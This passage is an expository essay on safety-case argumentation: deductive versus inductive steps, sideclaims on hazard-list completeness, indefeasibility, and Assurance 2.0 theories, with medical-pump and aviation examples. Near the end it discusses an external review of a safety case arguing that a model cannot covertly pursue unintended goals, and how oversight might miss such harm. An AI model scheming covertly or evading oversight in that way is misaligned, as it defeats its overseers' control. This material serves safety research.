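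Some steps of this kind need no list of cases. In another example, Murphy and colleagues show that event a always happens before event b by picking an intermediate event c and using two subclaims, that a precedes c and that c precedes b. The parent claim follows because "precedes" is transitive. An earlier set of slides, *Provably Deductive Assurance Cases* by Murphy, Chechik and colleagues (2021), applies similar reasoning to a vending machine. The machine never serves a drink before the customer pays and never restarts before it has served one, so it never restarts before the customer pays.

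The slides also describe how the team used Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to prove that a decomposition over a set is deductive if it meets two conditions, one of which is completeness. Lean can confirm that the parent claim follows from a complete list of subclaims, but somebody still has to prove that the list is complete, which is possible only if the set has a precise definition.

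A proof of this kind also covers only the model. The alarm query finds every state that the model marks as an alarm state, but it can't find a dangerous state that the modeller left out. In *Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM*, Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues (2020) conclude that nobody can fully formalise an assurance case, because formal methods depend on models that people validate informally. Murphy and colleagues (2021) called full formalisation undesirable as well as unrealistic, since people with different backgrounds have to review and understand the case. Machine checking is therefore useful for closed lists and for the logic of a step, but it gives almost no help in deciding whether a hazard list is complete.

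### Adding a class for everything else

The simplest way to complete an open list is to add a class for whatever the other classes leave out. Any hazard is hazard 1, hazard 2 or something else, so a list with these three classes can't have a gap. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest this for their two-hazard example, where they extend the case for both hazards together to cover "everything else".

The sideclaim is now true by construction. But engineers still have to support the new subclaim, that the system copes with every hazard not on the list, and they can't test a system against hazards no one has thought of. Sometimes they can show that a defence works whatever the cause. If the pump's reservoir holds less than a dangerous dose, one filling can't cause an overdose, whether the fault is in the software, the keypad or the nurse's typing. But the small reservoir doesn't protect against air in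 the line. A defence like this removes the need for a complete list of causes for one kind of harm, but the engineers still need a complete list of the kinds of harm.

Without such a defence, the engineers have only moved the gap from the sideclaim into a subclaim. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby's 2020 paper, part of an argument about reliability uses probabilities estimated by experts. They list two reasons for doubt: the method of obtaining the estimates may not be valid, and it may not give the same answers twice. A sideclaim states that there are no other sources of doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby are not sure that this is true, so they add a claim called "other doubts", which, like a placeholder sideclaim, marks the gap without closing it. They describe this claim as nugatory and treat the step as inductive.

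The extra class is also difficult to quantify. In a 2025 illustration, Bloomfield and Rushby assign 10% of the risk to the remaining cases and put 80% confidence in the claim that the system copes with them. It is hard to see how an assessor would arrive at either figure for hazards that nobody has identified.

### Relying on a competent team

Engineers can support the claim that a list of subclaims is complete by showing who produced it and how. In their 2022 report, Bloomfield and Rushby expect the argument to use the list of hazards and to cite evidence that a competent team carried out the hazard analysis using accepted practice. The analysis itself stays in a separate document, because including it would make the argument too large to follow.

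They discuss an example from a tutorial by Holloway, in which a teenager called Jon asks his father whether his friend Tim may drive him to a game. The father wants an argument that Tim is a safe driver, and the argument rests on four claims:

- Tim has met all the legal requirements for driving;
- he has not had an accident;
- he has a reputation for driving safely;
- nothing in his life at the moment is likely to make him drive less safely than usual.

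Bloomfield and Rushby find these four claims reasonable but doubt whether they cover the most important topics and whether they are sufficient. They would like specialists to write a separate account of driving safety among young men, with historical data and risk factors, and the list of claims in the argument would come from that account. The specialists might well arrive at the same four claims, but the father would then have a reason to think that nothing important was missing.

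This is an improvement where a long record exists, as it does for young drivers. A new kind of system may have no such record, and the case then has to rely more heavily on the team. But a competent team that follows accepted practice can still miss a hazard, so the step from "a competent team made this list" to "this list is complete" is inductive. Its strength depends on how much such teams usually miss.

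### How much do hazard analyses miss?

Measuring the completeness of a hazard list directly would require a full list of the system's hazards, which nobody has. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) instead compared the lists that two teams produced for the same group of London clinics, where pharmacists manage patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots.

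Each team had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. One team used the Structured What If Technique (SWIFT), in which facilitators go through a process step by step and ask what would happen if something went wrong. The other used Healthcare Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (HFMEA), which examines how each step could fail, scores each failure for likelihood and severity, and looks for causes. Both teams worked on the same day, with the same facilitators and the same diagram of the clinics' tasks. Two researchers then compared the lists.

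| | SWIFT team | HFMEA team |
|---|---|---|
| Length of session | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| Risks found | 61 | 72 |
| Also found by the other team | 17 | 16 |
| Partly found by the other team | 11 | 14 |
| Not found by the other team | 33 | 42 |

Neither list was complete, because each team missed more than half of what the other found. Some of the omissions were serious. The HFMEA team gave the highest rating to 12 of the risks it wanted to analyse further. The SWIFT team had partly identified five of these and fully identified none.

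Both teams also missed risks that people at the clinics already knew about. Earlier incident investigations had identified communication with other health services, particularly family doctors, as a key problem, but both lists largely omitted it. Potts and colleagues attribute this to the task diagram, which covered only work under the clinics' direct control. The HFMEA team raised the question of whether patients understood their treatment, then set it aside because it did not fit the method's structure. Neither team mentioned hygiene or the safe handling of needles, although the clinics take blood samples.

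Nine of the ten participants nevertheless thought that their workshop had identified the most serious hazards in patients' care. A team's opinion that its list is complete therefore seems weak evidence that it is.

This was a small study of one service. None of the participants had used either method before, and the HFMEA session was shorter than experts often recommend, so an experienced team with more time would probably have found more. But the shared facilitators and diagram should have made the two lists more alike. Potts and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Shebl and colleagues, in which two groups applied the same method to the same healthcare process. The groups described the process similarly but identified few of the same risks.

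These proportions may not hold in aviation or nuclear power, where teams have more training and a longer record of accidents to learn from. But the results suggest that a competent team and an accepted method are not enough to support a claim of completeness. Potts and colleagues recommend using several methods and combining the results with records of past incidents. A safety case could also include the number of new hazards a second team found working separately, which would be more informative to a reviewer than the first team's qualifications.

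### Estimating what nobody has found

The overlap between two lists can also give an estimate of how many items are on neither. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. Suppose they catch 100 fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. If 20 of the next 100 fish they catch have marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the population, so the lake holds about 500 fish.

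Potts and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the clinics. Counting partial matches as half, the HFMEA team found 37% of the risks on the SWIFT list. If it also found 37% of all the risks, its 72 items imply a total of about 195. Potts and colleagues used a slightly different formula, which gives 190. The two teams found roughly 110 different risks between them, so both would have missed about 80. The estimate is very uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the 37% runs from 26% to 49%, which corresponds to a total between about 150 and 280.

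The method assumes that a risk one team finds is no more likely than any other to be found by the second team. Obvious risks break this assumption because both teams tend to find them, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. Matching errors can make the estimate too high if two descriptions of the same risk look different. The estimate also can't include risks outside the scope of both analyses, such as those in communication with family doctors.

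A different method, Good-Turing estimation, needs only one set of findings. It is named after the statisticians' tool that I. J. Good published from Alan Turing's ideas, and it estimates the chance that the next finding will be of a new kind. Suppose testers have recorded 200 findings and sorted them into categories, and 6 of the categories contain exactly one finding. The estimate is

6 / 200 = 0.03

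or about 3%. To see why, imagine taking each of the 200 findings in turn and treating it as the latest one. It would have been new to the testers only if no other finding belonged to its category, and this is true of 6 findings out of 200.

With only six such categories the figure is rough, and a repeat of the exercise could easily give 2% or 4%. It is also a percentage of findings, so the number of people affected depends on how often findings occur. If one use in a thousand produces a finding, about 3 uses in 100,000 will produce one from a category the testers have never seen. For a product used a million times a day, that is about 30 a day. The estimate does not show whether these come from one missing category or from hundreds of rare ones, or how much harm they would do.

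A more basic requirement is that the 200 findings resemble a random sample from the conditions of use. Testers usually return to faults they already know about, which adds findings without adding categories. If 100 of the 200 findings came from deliberately reproducing known faults, the testers should leave these out, which raises the estimate to at least 6%. They may also never have tested some conditions. If they tried the pump only in a warm laboratory, the calculation would still give 3% even if the cold in an ambulance caused a new kind of failure every day.

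The method is therefore better at showing that a list is incomplete than at showing that it is complete. If a large share of recent findings are each the only one in their category, the engineers haven't finished looking. A small share supports the sideclaim only if they can also show that the tests represent the conditions in which people will use the system, and that claim needs its own evidence.

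## Whether every step should be deductive

Engineers can make a decomposition deductive by claiming that their hazard list is complete, but the evidence for that claim is inductive, so it is fair to ask what they gain. Bloomfield and Rushby want steps to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". Many steps in current safety cases are inductive, and some specialists think they have to be.

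Both sides agree that the argument as a whole is inductive. Rushby (2017) explains in the slides *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance* that no case can prove its top claim, because the world is uncertain, engineers have incomplete knowledge of it and even of their own system, and their tools and reasoning may be flawed. The sides disagree about where in the tree the uncertainty should go. Rushby wants all of it at the bottom, in the steps from evidence to the lowest claims, and none in the steps from claims to other claims.

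### The stopped clock

Part of the reason comes from epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge. In *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2020) retells an example from Bertrand Russell. Alice sees a clock that reads two o'clock and believes it is two o'clock. She is right, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief is true and justified, yet most people would hesitate to say she knows the time. The example is a problem for the old definition of knowledge as justified true belief, which few philosophers have accepted since Edmund Gettier published two similar cases in 1963.

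An assurance engineer would fault Alice's justification, because she never considered that the clock might be faulty. The indefeasibility criterion excludes justifications like hers. A belief is indefeasible if no new information would make its holder give it up or, more realistically, if nobody can imagine such information. "The clock has stopped" is a defeater for Alice's belief, and she could have discovered it by watching the minute hand for a while.

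The criterion has its own difficulties. Suppose we see Tom Grabit steal a library book. His mother says that he is away and that his identical twin was in the library, which would defeat our belief. But she has dementia, and there is no twin. The criterion should therefore require only that no defeater remains undefeated, which seems to lead to an infinite regress. Rushby leaves this problem to philosophers because he needs only a standard for when a belief about a system is justified well enough, not a definition of knowledge.

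Bloomfield and Rushby expect every safety case to have some residual doubts. They still call a case indefeasible if the people responsible have examined these doubts and made a conscious decision about them, but a doubt that nobody has noticed makes the case defeasible. They object to inductive steps for this reason. If the premises only make the parent claim likely, the premises could be true and the parent claim false in some way the author has not stated.

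### Natural language deductivism

*On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments* (Rushby, 2015) divides the argument into two parts. At the bottom, an assessor decides whether the evidence for each claim is strong enough to pass a threshold. If it is, the claim becomes a premise. In every step above that, the premises must entail the parent claim. The result is like a proof in ordinary language, except that its premises are plausible rather than certain, so its conclusion is only plausible too. This approach is known as natural language deductivism.

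The philosopher Trudy Govier coined the term as a criticism, arguing that deductivism misrepresents informal argument. Rushby allows that weaker standards may suit other kinds of argument, but adopts the label "with pride" for safety cases. This seems a fair answer, because Govier was objecting to a description of how people argue, while Rushby is recommending how engineers should argue, though he still has to show that his recommendation is good.

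*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes a looser version of the deductive requirement, in which a case can contain inductive steps as long as each one crosses a predefined threshold of probability or credibility. This requires someone to judge how probable the parent claim is given its premises, which Rushby doubts anyone can do.

### Why Rushby rejects inductive steps

His argument starts from a step in which some subclaims suggest a parent claim. Adding some missing premise, which he calls *a*, would make the step deductive. If no premise could do this, the step is a fallacy. The doubt in the step is therefore doubt about *a*. The safety case's authors should add anything they know about *a* to the argument, and if they know nothing about it, they cannot estimate the doubt.

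The last part seems hasty, because people can estimate how much is missing without knowing what it is. The overlap between the two London teams' hazard lists suggested that both had missed about 80 risks. But Rushby could reply that such an estimate is evidence about completeness and that a sideclaim gives it an obvious place in the argument.

Rushby also argues that reviewers can check deductive steps one at a time, which matters because they cannot grasp a large case as a whole. For each step, they ask whether the subclaims entail the parent claim, and then whether each claim has the same meaning where the argument establishes it and where the argument uses it. In an inductive step, he thinks the gap between the subclaims and the parent claim is either negligible, in which case the author could have called the step deductive, or addressed elsewhere in the case, in which case the reviewer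 has to look there. He omits a third possibility, that the gap matters and the author openly accepts it. A reviewer could still judge such a step by itself, though someone would have to keep track of how the gaps add up.

One response is to put numbers on the gaps. In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026), each link in the argument carries two judgements: how credible the conclusion is if the premise is true, and how credible it is if the premise is false. The paper uses "opinions" for this, but ordinary probabilities show the idea. Suppose the conclusion is 95% likely if the premise is true and 20% likely if it is false, and the assessor is 90% sure of the premise. Confidence in the conclusion is then

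0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.875

or about 88%. The gap in the inference is now explicit, because 5% of doubt would remain even if the premise were certain. This answers Rushby only if experts can supply such figures reliably. It also gives an engineer little idea of what to fix.

### Does the sideclaim only move the doubt?

Graydon argues in *Formal Assurance Arguments* that induction in safety arguments is unavoidable. In his example, the premises are that engineers carried out hazard identification adequately and that they have acceptably managed all the hazards they identified. The conclusion is that they have acceptably managed all hazards. An accident caused by an unidentified hazard would refute the conclusion without refuting either premise. Changing the first premise to "all hazards have been identified" makes the argument deductive, but in his view this would "merely relocate the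 unavoidable induction".

Rushby would object only to the word "merely" in that sentence. He deliberately moves the doubt into the evidence that the hazard analysis is complete, where assessors can weigh the method, its past record and the team's diligence. "This is not a trick", he insists, because people who write inductive steps have no criterion for how close to deductive a step must be.

Logic gives Graydon some support. Let C again stand for all the subclaims together and P for the parent claim. An author can make any step deductive by adding the sideclaim "if C, then P", since C and this sideclaim together entail P. This works even for a nonsensical step, since "the moon is full" and "if the moon is full, the reactor is safe" entail that the reactor is safe. "If C, then P" is also the weakest sideclaim that works, because any sideclaim that makes the step deductive entails it.

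Making a step deductive need not change the amount of doubt. Suppose an assessor is certain of C and 95% confident that P is true. In an inductive step from C to P, the remaining 5% of doubt is about the inference. Adding the sideclaim "if C, then P" makes the step deductive, but the assessor should be only 95% confident in the sideclaim, so the same doubt is now about that claim. Any benefit must come from how people respond to seeing the condition written down as a claim that needs evidence.

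Rushby comes close to saying this himself when he discusses less critical software, for which DO-178C requires as few as 26 objectives instead of 71. A developer might accept weaker evidence for the same claim, or use that evidence as strong support for a weaker claim, which then supports its parent only inductively. Rushby concedes that one could see no difference between the two. He approves of only the first, on what he calls pragmatic grounds, because reviewers have a rigorous procedure for checking deductive steps but none for inductive ones.

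A further objection comes from the philosophy of science. A metal bar lengthens in proportion to the rise in its temperature, but not if some unyielding material encases part of it, or if someone is hammering one end flat. The list of exceptions has no obvious end, which the philosopher Carl Hempel thought was a real problem for scientific theories, though others disagree. If even this law holds only "other things being equal", it may seem unreasonable to expect more of a safety argument. Rushby treats the exceptions like hazards. The writer of the safety case lists the conditions, claims that the list is sufficient and gives evidence for that claim. Rushby admits that nobody can be sure of having found them all, but a writer who makes the step deductive says "this is where we make our stand" and commits to the list, whereas an inductive step allows that there may be other conditions.

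Claiming that the listed hazards are the only ones gives reviewers a definite statement to attack, but it can also create false certainty. A manager who reads "these are the only hazards" may never look far enough down the argument tree to learn that the support is one two-hour workshop. "These are the hazards we found" is a weaker claim, and readers can see that at once.

Indefeasibility could also lead authors to overload a case with replies to far-fetched objections. Rushby relies on good engineering management to prevent this, and expects reviewers of a nearly finished case to dismiss most such objections quickly, because the case will already record why they fail.

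Rushby is less confident about systems whose possible situations engineers cannot list in advance. His 2017 slides give the example of Air France flight 447, whose automation handed control back to the pilots after the airspeed sensors froze. A more capable autopilot could hold pitch and thrust constant, as pilots are instructed to do, but this is not safe, so nobody could certify it as safe. He considers whether to relax indefeasibility in such cases or to accept much weaker evidence. For self-driving cars, he also considers keeping indefeasibility and changing the claim to "no worse than human". He ends the slides by asking for ideas.

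### One step written both ways

In the inductive version of the software testing step, the three subclaims about the oracle, the procedure and the software together support the parent claim that the test process is sound. If each subclaim has good evidence, a reviewer can agree that the parent claim is likely and move on to the next step.

In the second version, the engineers keep the same subclaims and evidence but add the placeholder sideclaim "something is missing here", without support. The placeholder has to stand for whatever premise would complete the step, because the three subclaims and the literal statement that something is missing do not entail that the test process is sound. The weakest such premise is "if these three subclaims are true, the test process is sound".

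The placeholder shows the reviewer where the author sees a gap, but not what is missing or how much it matters. It gives no hint that the network might have corrupted the test results. A careful reviewer would learn just as much if the step were labelled "inductive".

The practical difference is in what happens next. Because the unsupported sideclaim leaves everything above it unsupported, the engineers can't finish the case without returning to this step. The placeholder also affects any trial calculation of confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using exaggerated figures to find out where work would help most, such as 95% for a claim with high confidence and 1% for a placeholder. If the doubts are independent, confidence in the parent claim is the product of the figures:

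| Sideclaim | Calculation | Confidence in the parent claim |
|---|---|---|
| None, with the gap ignored | 0.95³ | 86% |
| Placeholder | 0.95³ × 0.01 | 0.9% |
| "Nothing else threatens the testing", with good evidence | 0.95⁴ | 81% |

The 0.9% is not credible, because the 1% is a placeholder and not an estimate. But the table shows that further work on the sideclaim would have the most effect. Improving the evidence for the oracle from 95% to 99% would hardly change the result while the placeholder remains.

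The method works only if authors use placeholders sparingly. If most steps have one, the top claim stays unsupported for most of the project, and people may stop paying attention to that. Near a deadline, authors may also be tempted to replace "something is missing here" with "nothing else threatens the testing" and attach meeting minutes as evidence. The case would then look finished but no longer record the original doubt, which labelling the step inductive would at least have kept visible.

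### Evidence from reviewers

An experiment would be the natural way to settle the dispute. Researchers would plant the same omissions in two versions of the same argument, one in inductive form and one with sideclaims, give each version to a different group of reviewers, and count how many omissions each group found. No published experiment of this kind seems to exist.

The closest evidence comes from Graydon's survey of 20 papers that proposed or discussed formal versions of safety, security or similar arguments. Six claimed or implied that machine checking would justify more confidence in the conclusions, but none gave substantial evidence of a benefit. Only one tried to show that arguments contain the kind of error a machine could catch, citing a review in which Greenwell and colleagues found seven kinds of fallacy in three safety arguments.

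Graydon went back to that review. Its counts add up to 45 flaws, and the most common were reasons that did not suit the claim (16) and misleading use of language (10). None of the seven kinds of flaw is strictly a formal fallacy, which is an error visible in the argument's form alone. He illustrates the difference with a short computer proof. Banks are next to rivers, and the Desert Bank is a bank, so the Desert Bank is next to a river. The computer accepts the proof because it treats both uses of "bank" as the same term, although they have different meanings.

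Some of these findings could nevertheless support the use of sideclaims. Four of the flaws were hasty generalisations from some members of a set to all of them, and two were arguments that the whole must have a property because its parts do. These arguments fail on completeness and distribution, conditions that a deductive step requires the author to state. Graydon warns that an author can assert such conditions without support and that a proof checker cannot test them. A human reviewer can, and may be more likely to if the conditions are written down, but this is a guess that nothing in the review would confirm.

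Graydon also worries that formal logic would exclude managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors who never learned to read it. Some advocates of formal methods partly share this concern. Nemouchi, Foster and colleagues (2019) discuss machine-checked logic as a remedy for fallacies but acknowledge that assurance cases are mainly for people to read. The worry applies less to Assurance 2.0, because an author can write a deductive step in plain English. Software can then do some of the checking. For example, *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) applies an automated reasoning engine to Assurance 2.0 cases.

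No one knows whether people reliably catch formal fallacies without such help. Graydon proposes measuring how many they miss and how long a review takes, and testing how well readers from different professions understand a formal argument compared with an informal one. In 2015, Rushby also called for experiments, after conceding that strictly deductive steps may be very difficult to construct.

### Marking the kind of inference

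Software tools could at least record which steps an author considers deductive. The Object Management Group, an industry standards body, maintains the *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel*, a common format for storing assurance cases and exchanging them between tools. Draft text for version 2.4 would let authors mark the type of each inference, and the draft's summary gives inductive as the default.

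The detailed definitions are less clear. The default value is named "collective", which means that each premise is necessary for the conclusion and that all of them together are sufficient. The draft describes this value as "meant for inductive arguments", but if the premises are sufficient, the conclusion must be true whenever they are, so the step is deductive. Another value, "probable", means that a premise makes the conclusion more probable, which is much closer to the usual sense of "inductive". Two tools could therefore read the same marking differently. The published version, 2.3, has a related problem. In the still-open issue *ArgumentReasoning Connection to AssertedInference is Underspecified in SACM v2.3*, Wheeler complains that this version does not properly define how the reasoning for a step connects to the inference.

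The default also matters. Bloomfield and Rushby want authors to justify each inductive step, but the draft makes steps inductive by default, so an author who never opens the setting would produce a case in which every step is inductive. A reviewer could not then tell whether the author had looked for the missing premise.

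## How chains of sideclaims end

Suppose the drug pump's engineers add a third hazard, air in the line, to their list. The sideclaim of their decomposition is that the pump has no other hazards. They support it by arguing that their method of hazard analysis suits a pump and that a competent team applied it carefully. This new argument step has its own sideclaim, that such a team using such a method would not have missed a serious hazard.

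The claim that the team was competent also needs support, so the engineers cite training certificates and the minutes of the workshop. The sideclaim is that these records are genuine and describe the people who did the work. If a reviewer doubts this, the engineers can cite an audit of the company's record-keeping, and the reviewer can then ask why anyone should trust the auditor. Each answer adds a step with its own sideclaim, so the structure of the argument does not by itself end the chain.

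### Achilles and the Tortoise

The chain resembles the puzzle in Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895). Achilles offers the Tortoise the premises that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a particular triangle are equal to the same thing. He concludes that the two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts both premises but not the conclusion. Achilles therefore asks it to accept a third premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise accepts this premise but still not the conclusion, so Achilles adds a fourth, that if the first three are true, the conclusion must be true. Achilles is still adding premises when the story ends.

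The usual lesson is that a rule of inference is different from a premise. Achilles' first two premises already entailed his conclusion, so the third added nothing. More premises won't help someone who refuses to draw a conclusion from premises that entail it.

A sideclaim adds information to the argument. "The pump controls these three hazards" does not entail "the pump controls all its hazards", because there may be a fourth. The sideclaim that there is no fourth is a statement about the pump that could be false. Once the engineers add it, the premises entail the parent claim, so the inference needs no further premise.

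The weakest sideclaim, "if the subclaims are true, the parent claim is true", looks much more like the premise that Achilles adds. But it is still a claim about the pump, and an unlisted hazard that nobody controls would make it false. Suppose a Tortoise accepts it and asks for one more premise: "if the subclaims are true, and their truth guarantees the parent claim, then the parent claim is true". This is true of every system, so nobody needs evidence for it. Carroll's regress therefore yields only trivial premises after the first one.

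Eliminative argumentation, a method of building a case by refuting doubts about it, has an "Is OK" symbol for this point. An author attaches it to an inference rule that is a tautology and so leaves no objection to answer (*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, 2024).

In its formal reading, Assurance 2.0 turns each reasoning step into a single premise, as Achilles does at first. The premise is that if the sideclaim and subclaims are true, so is the parent claim. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, call these premises a priori because people believe them by understanding the written justification rather than by looking at evidence. The parent claim then follows by ordinary logic, which nobody has to list as a further premise.

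### The regress of justification

The questions about the pump's hazard analysis are not trivial in this way, because the certificates could be forged. Philosophers have known since antiquity that a chain of reasons must go on forever, return to an earlier claim, or stop at a claim with no further support. A safety case is finite and its rules forbid circular reasoning, so someone has to decide where each chain stops.

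Bloomfield and Rushby use indefeasibility as the "stopping condition", which means the engineers may stop adding sideclaims when they are confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision. A forged certificate could change the decision if the case for the hazard list relies on the team's competence alone. It would matter much less if a second team, working separately, had produced nearly the same list. The engineers may therefore gain more from a second hazard analysis than from more checks on the first team's certificates.

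Someone could also question the judgement that no remaining doubt matters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) lists this among the barriers to assessing confidence. Practitioners said that an analyst may not know whether to trust the assessment, and one example was the rule for when to stop looking for defeaters. No further rule seems able to remove this problem, but a safety case can at least record where its authors stopped and why.

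### What a branch may end in

The Assurance 2.0 rules on how a branch of an argument may end have changed. In June 2022, Bloomfield and Rushby required every branch of a complete argument to end in evidence or, exceptionally, a calculation. They treated a claim with nothing beneath it as a sign that the argument was unfinished. In a footnote, they conceded that such a claim could also be read as an assumption. They thought it would be useful to distinguish assumptions from unfinished claims, and said they might revise the rules as they gained experience with their software.

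By 2024 they had a longer list, in which a branch could end in evidence, a specially marked assumption, a reference to a separate subcase, or a defeater that the authors had accepted as a residual doubt. The December 2025 report gives the same four endings.

Calculations are no longer on the list, but an argument can still include a calculation as an ordinary step with subclaims beneath it, or use its result as evidence. The 2024 paper takes the second approach for complex reasoning, such as a formal proof that a program meets its specification, which people do outside the argument.

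Each ending leaves a different question open:

| Ending | Example for the pump | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The minutes of the hazard workshop | Whether the minutes are accurate, and how strongly they support the claim |
| Calculation | The reservoir's volume times the drug's concentration comes to less than a dangerous dose | Whether the two figures are right for the drug and the pump in use |
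| Labelled assumption | Nurses will use only the manufacturer's tubing | Whether they will |
| Completed subcase | A separate safety case for the battery | Whether it covers this battery in this pump, and is still up to date |
| Accepted residual doubt | Three faults at the same time might disable the alarm | Whether the risk is as small as the people who accepted it believed |

An assumption is the easiest ending to write, so it is probably the easiest to misuse. In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby have assessors or other specialists estimate the probability that each assumption is true. Some estimates may be purely subjective. Others, such as the chance that more than a certain number of sensors will fail, may draw on past data and reliability analysis, and they suggest that assumptions of this kind should "perhaps be expanded into a subargument". The "perhaps" seems too cautious,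 because if engineers have data for a claim but label it an assumption, reviewers have no reason to look for the data.

Assumptions are well suited to matters outside the engineers' control, such as the tubing that hospitals buy. The manufacturer can repeat the assumption in the pump's instructions so that each hospital can check whether it meets the condition.

The 2024 paper also allows an author to leave a sideclaim as an explicit assumption instead of supporting it with an argument or a subcase. The pump's engineers could therefore write "there are no other hazards", label it an assumption and stop there. Their argument would have the right structure but would be unlikely to meet the indefeasibility criterion, because a missing hazard is the kind of information that would change the decision.

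A reference to a subcase can be just as empty. The 2024 paper allows references to undeveloped subcases, which is useful while several teams work in parallel. Bloomfield and Rushby's October 2024 summary requires the subcase to be complete. The stricter rule is the right one for approving the pump, because an unwritten subcase supports nothing. Reviewers can either expand a completed subcase in place or assess it separately and rely on its top claim, as a mathematician relies on a lemma. Separate assessment keeps the main argument short, but some readers will then rely on an argument they haven't read.

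### Circular support

The 2022 report forbids circles of links between claims. It doesn't give a reason, but an example shows why. Suppose the engineers argue that the hazard list is complete because the team was competent, and that the team was competent because it produced a complete list. Let L be "the list is complete" and T be "the team was competent". The two steps are

T → L and L → T

Both statements are true if L and T are both true, but also if both are false, so the circle can't establish either claim. If the engineers are certain of both steps, they must be equally confident in L and T, but that confidence could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

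Two claims may share support without creating a circle. For example, the workshop's minutes can be evidence both that the team was competent and that it followed the method. Bloomfield and Rushby's software also lets authors put links in a claim's description. In a drone's safety case, a description might contain a table that links each objective of a standard to the place where the case meets it. These links help readers navigate the case but provide no logical support, so they can't make an argument circular.

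Software can easily detect a circle of links within one diagram, but a circle may also run through other documents. For example, the safety case may cite the hazard report to show that the list of hazards is complete, while the hazard report cites the safety case to show that the team was qualified. Each document seems well supported until a reviewer follows the references in both directions.

### Citing a theory

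Further down the chain, the claims have less to do with the pump. A company faces the same questions about its hazard workshops and record-keeping for every product it makes. In Assurance 2.0, authors can answer these questions by citing a theory, which is a separately written and reviewed account of a method. The theory explains how the method works, when it is suitable and what claims it can support, and includes an argument for trusting the method.

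Bloomfield and Rushby's main example concerns modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, a demanding measure of how thoroughly tests exercise a program's decisions. Suppose an aircraft's software deploys the thrust reversers only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. To achieve MC/DC, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself:

| Wheels on the ground | Lever pulled | Reversers deploy |
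|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | No |

The first two tests differ only in the wheels, and the first and third differ only in the lever. The engineers don't need to test the fourth combination. A decision with n independent conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, so ten conditions require at least 11 tests instead of all 1,024 combinations.

The theory also has to explain how coverage supports the claim that the software contains no unreachable code. Engineers write the tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the program those tests exercise. If some code never runs, either the tests have missed part of a requirement or the code serves no requirement. Full coverage therefore rules out a leftover routine that no required behaviour uses.

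Before using a theory, a team checks the sideclaims marked as preconditions. For MC/DC, a sensible precondition would be that engineers derived the tests from the requirements. If they wrote the tests by reading the code instead, they could easily include one that runs a leftover debugging routine, and they would then reach full coverage without learning that the routine serves no purpose.

Next, if the theory has a template, the team fills it in. A template is a general argument with blanks for a system's details. In an example from the 2022 report, "requirements for X are correct" becomes a claim about the safety monitor of a particular quadcopter. Filling in the blanks gives the team its subclaims and sideclaims and shows what evidence it needs.

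The team then has to discharge those sideclaims for its own system. For MC/DC, it must show from its own records that it measured coverage on the object code, because the theory gives a reason for the measurement but no evidence that the team made it.

The safety case must also give reasons to trust the theory, such as who wrote and reviewed it and where others have used it. In the 2024 revision of their 2022 report, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that widely used theories could become "pre-certified". A team that cited one would still have to show that it was appropriate and that they had applied it correctly, but would not generally have to defend the theory again. In the October 2024 summary, they argue that standards bodies should publish theories instead of guidelines. This would make up for the missing rationale in DO-178C.

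### Does a theory hide the regress?

A sceptic might object that citing a theory doesn't end the chain. The theory's argument has sideclaims that also need support, so the citation only moves the chain into a document that reviewers of the safety case may never read.

The sceptic is right as a matter of logic, because a theory of MC/DC depends on claims about test methods and the tools that measure coverage. The branches supporting those claims have to end in evidence, assumptions or one of the other permitted endings.

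If 40 projects use MC/DC, a shared theory lets specialists examine the method once, in more depth than any of the 40 teams could manage. Each project's reviewers can then concentrate on whether the theory's conditions hold for their software. If someone on one project finds a leftover routine in fully covered code, the specialists can look for the mistake in the theory and correct it for every project. Until they do, the same mistake may affect all 40 safety cases, and the projects will need to know which version of the theory they relied on.

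A theory has these advantages only if someone has written it down. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), for example, six reviewers used Assurance 2.0 to examine Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The case cited no theory, so the reviewers could not check whether a theory was valid in this context or whether the case met the theory's criteria.

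The argument nevertheless relied on several implicit theories. The reviewers wrote one out, which held that a misaligned model can cause severe harm only if it has both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. This theory rested partly on the premise that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers found little support for that premise beyond a short paragraph asserting that oversight of employees had worked well enough in the past, so this branch of the argument in effect ended in an unlabelled assumption.

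The reviewers then looked for counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million.

Both events show that ordinary oversight can miss a single disastrous change even when nobody is trying to hide it, which is a good reason to doubt the premise about humans. They were accidents, though, so they don't show that a model could do the same thing deliberately. The Knight Capital example is weaker because the loss is well below the $1 billion that the reviewers set as the financial threshold for severe harm. If DeepMind had written the theory down separately, with its conditions and evidence, other specialists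 could have raised these objections before a safety case depended on it.

### Labels for unsupported claims

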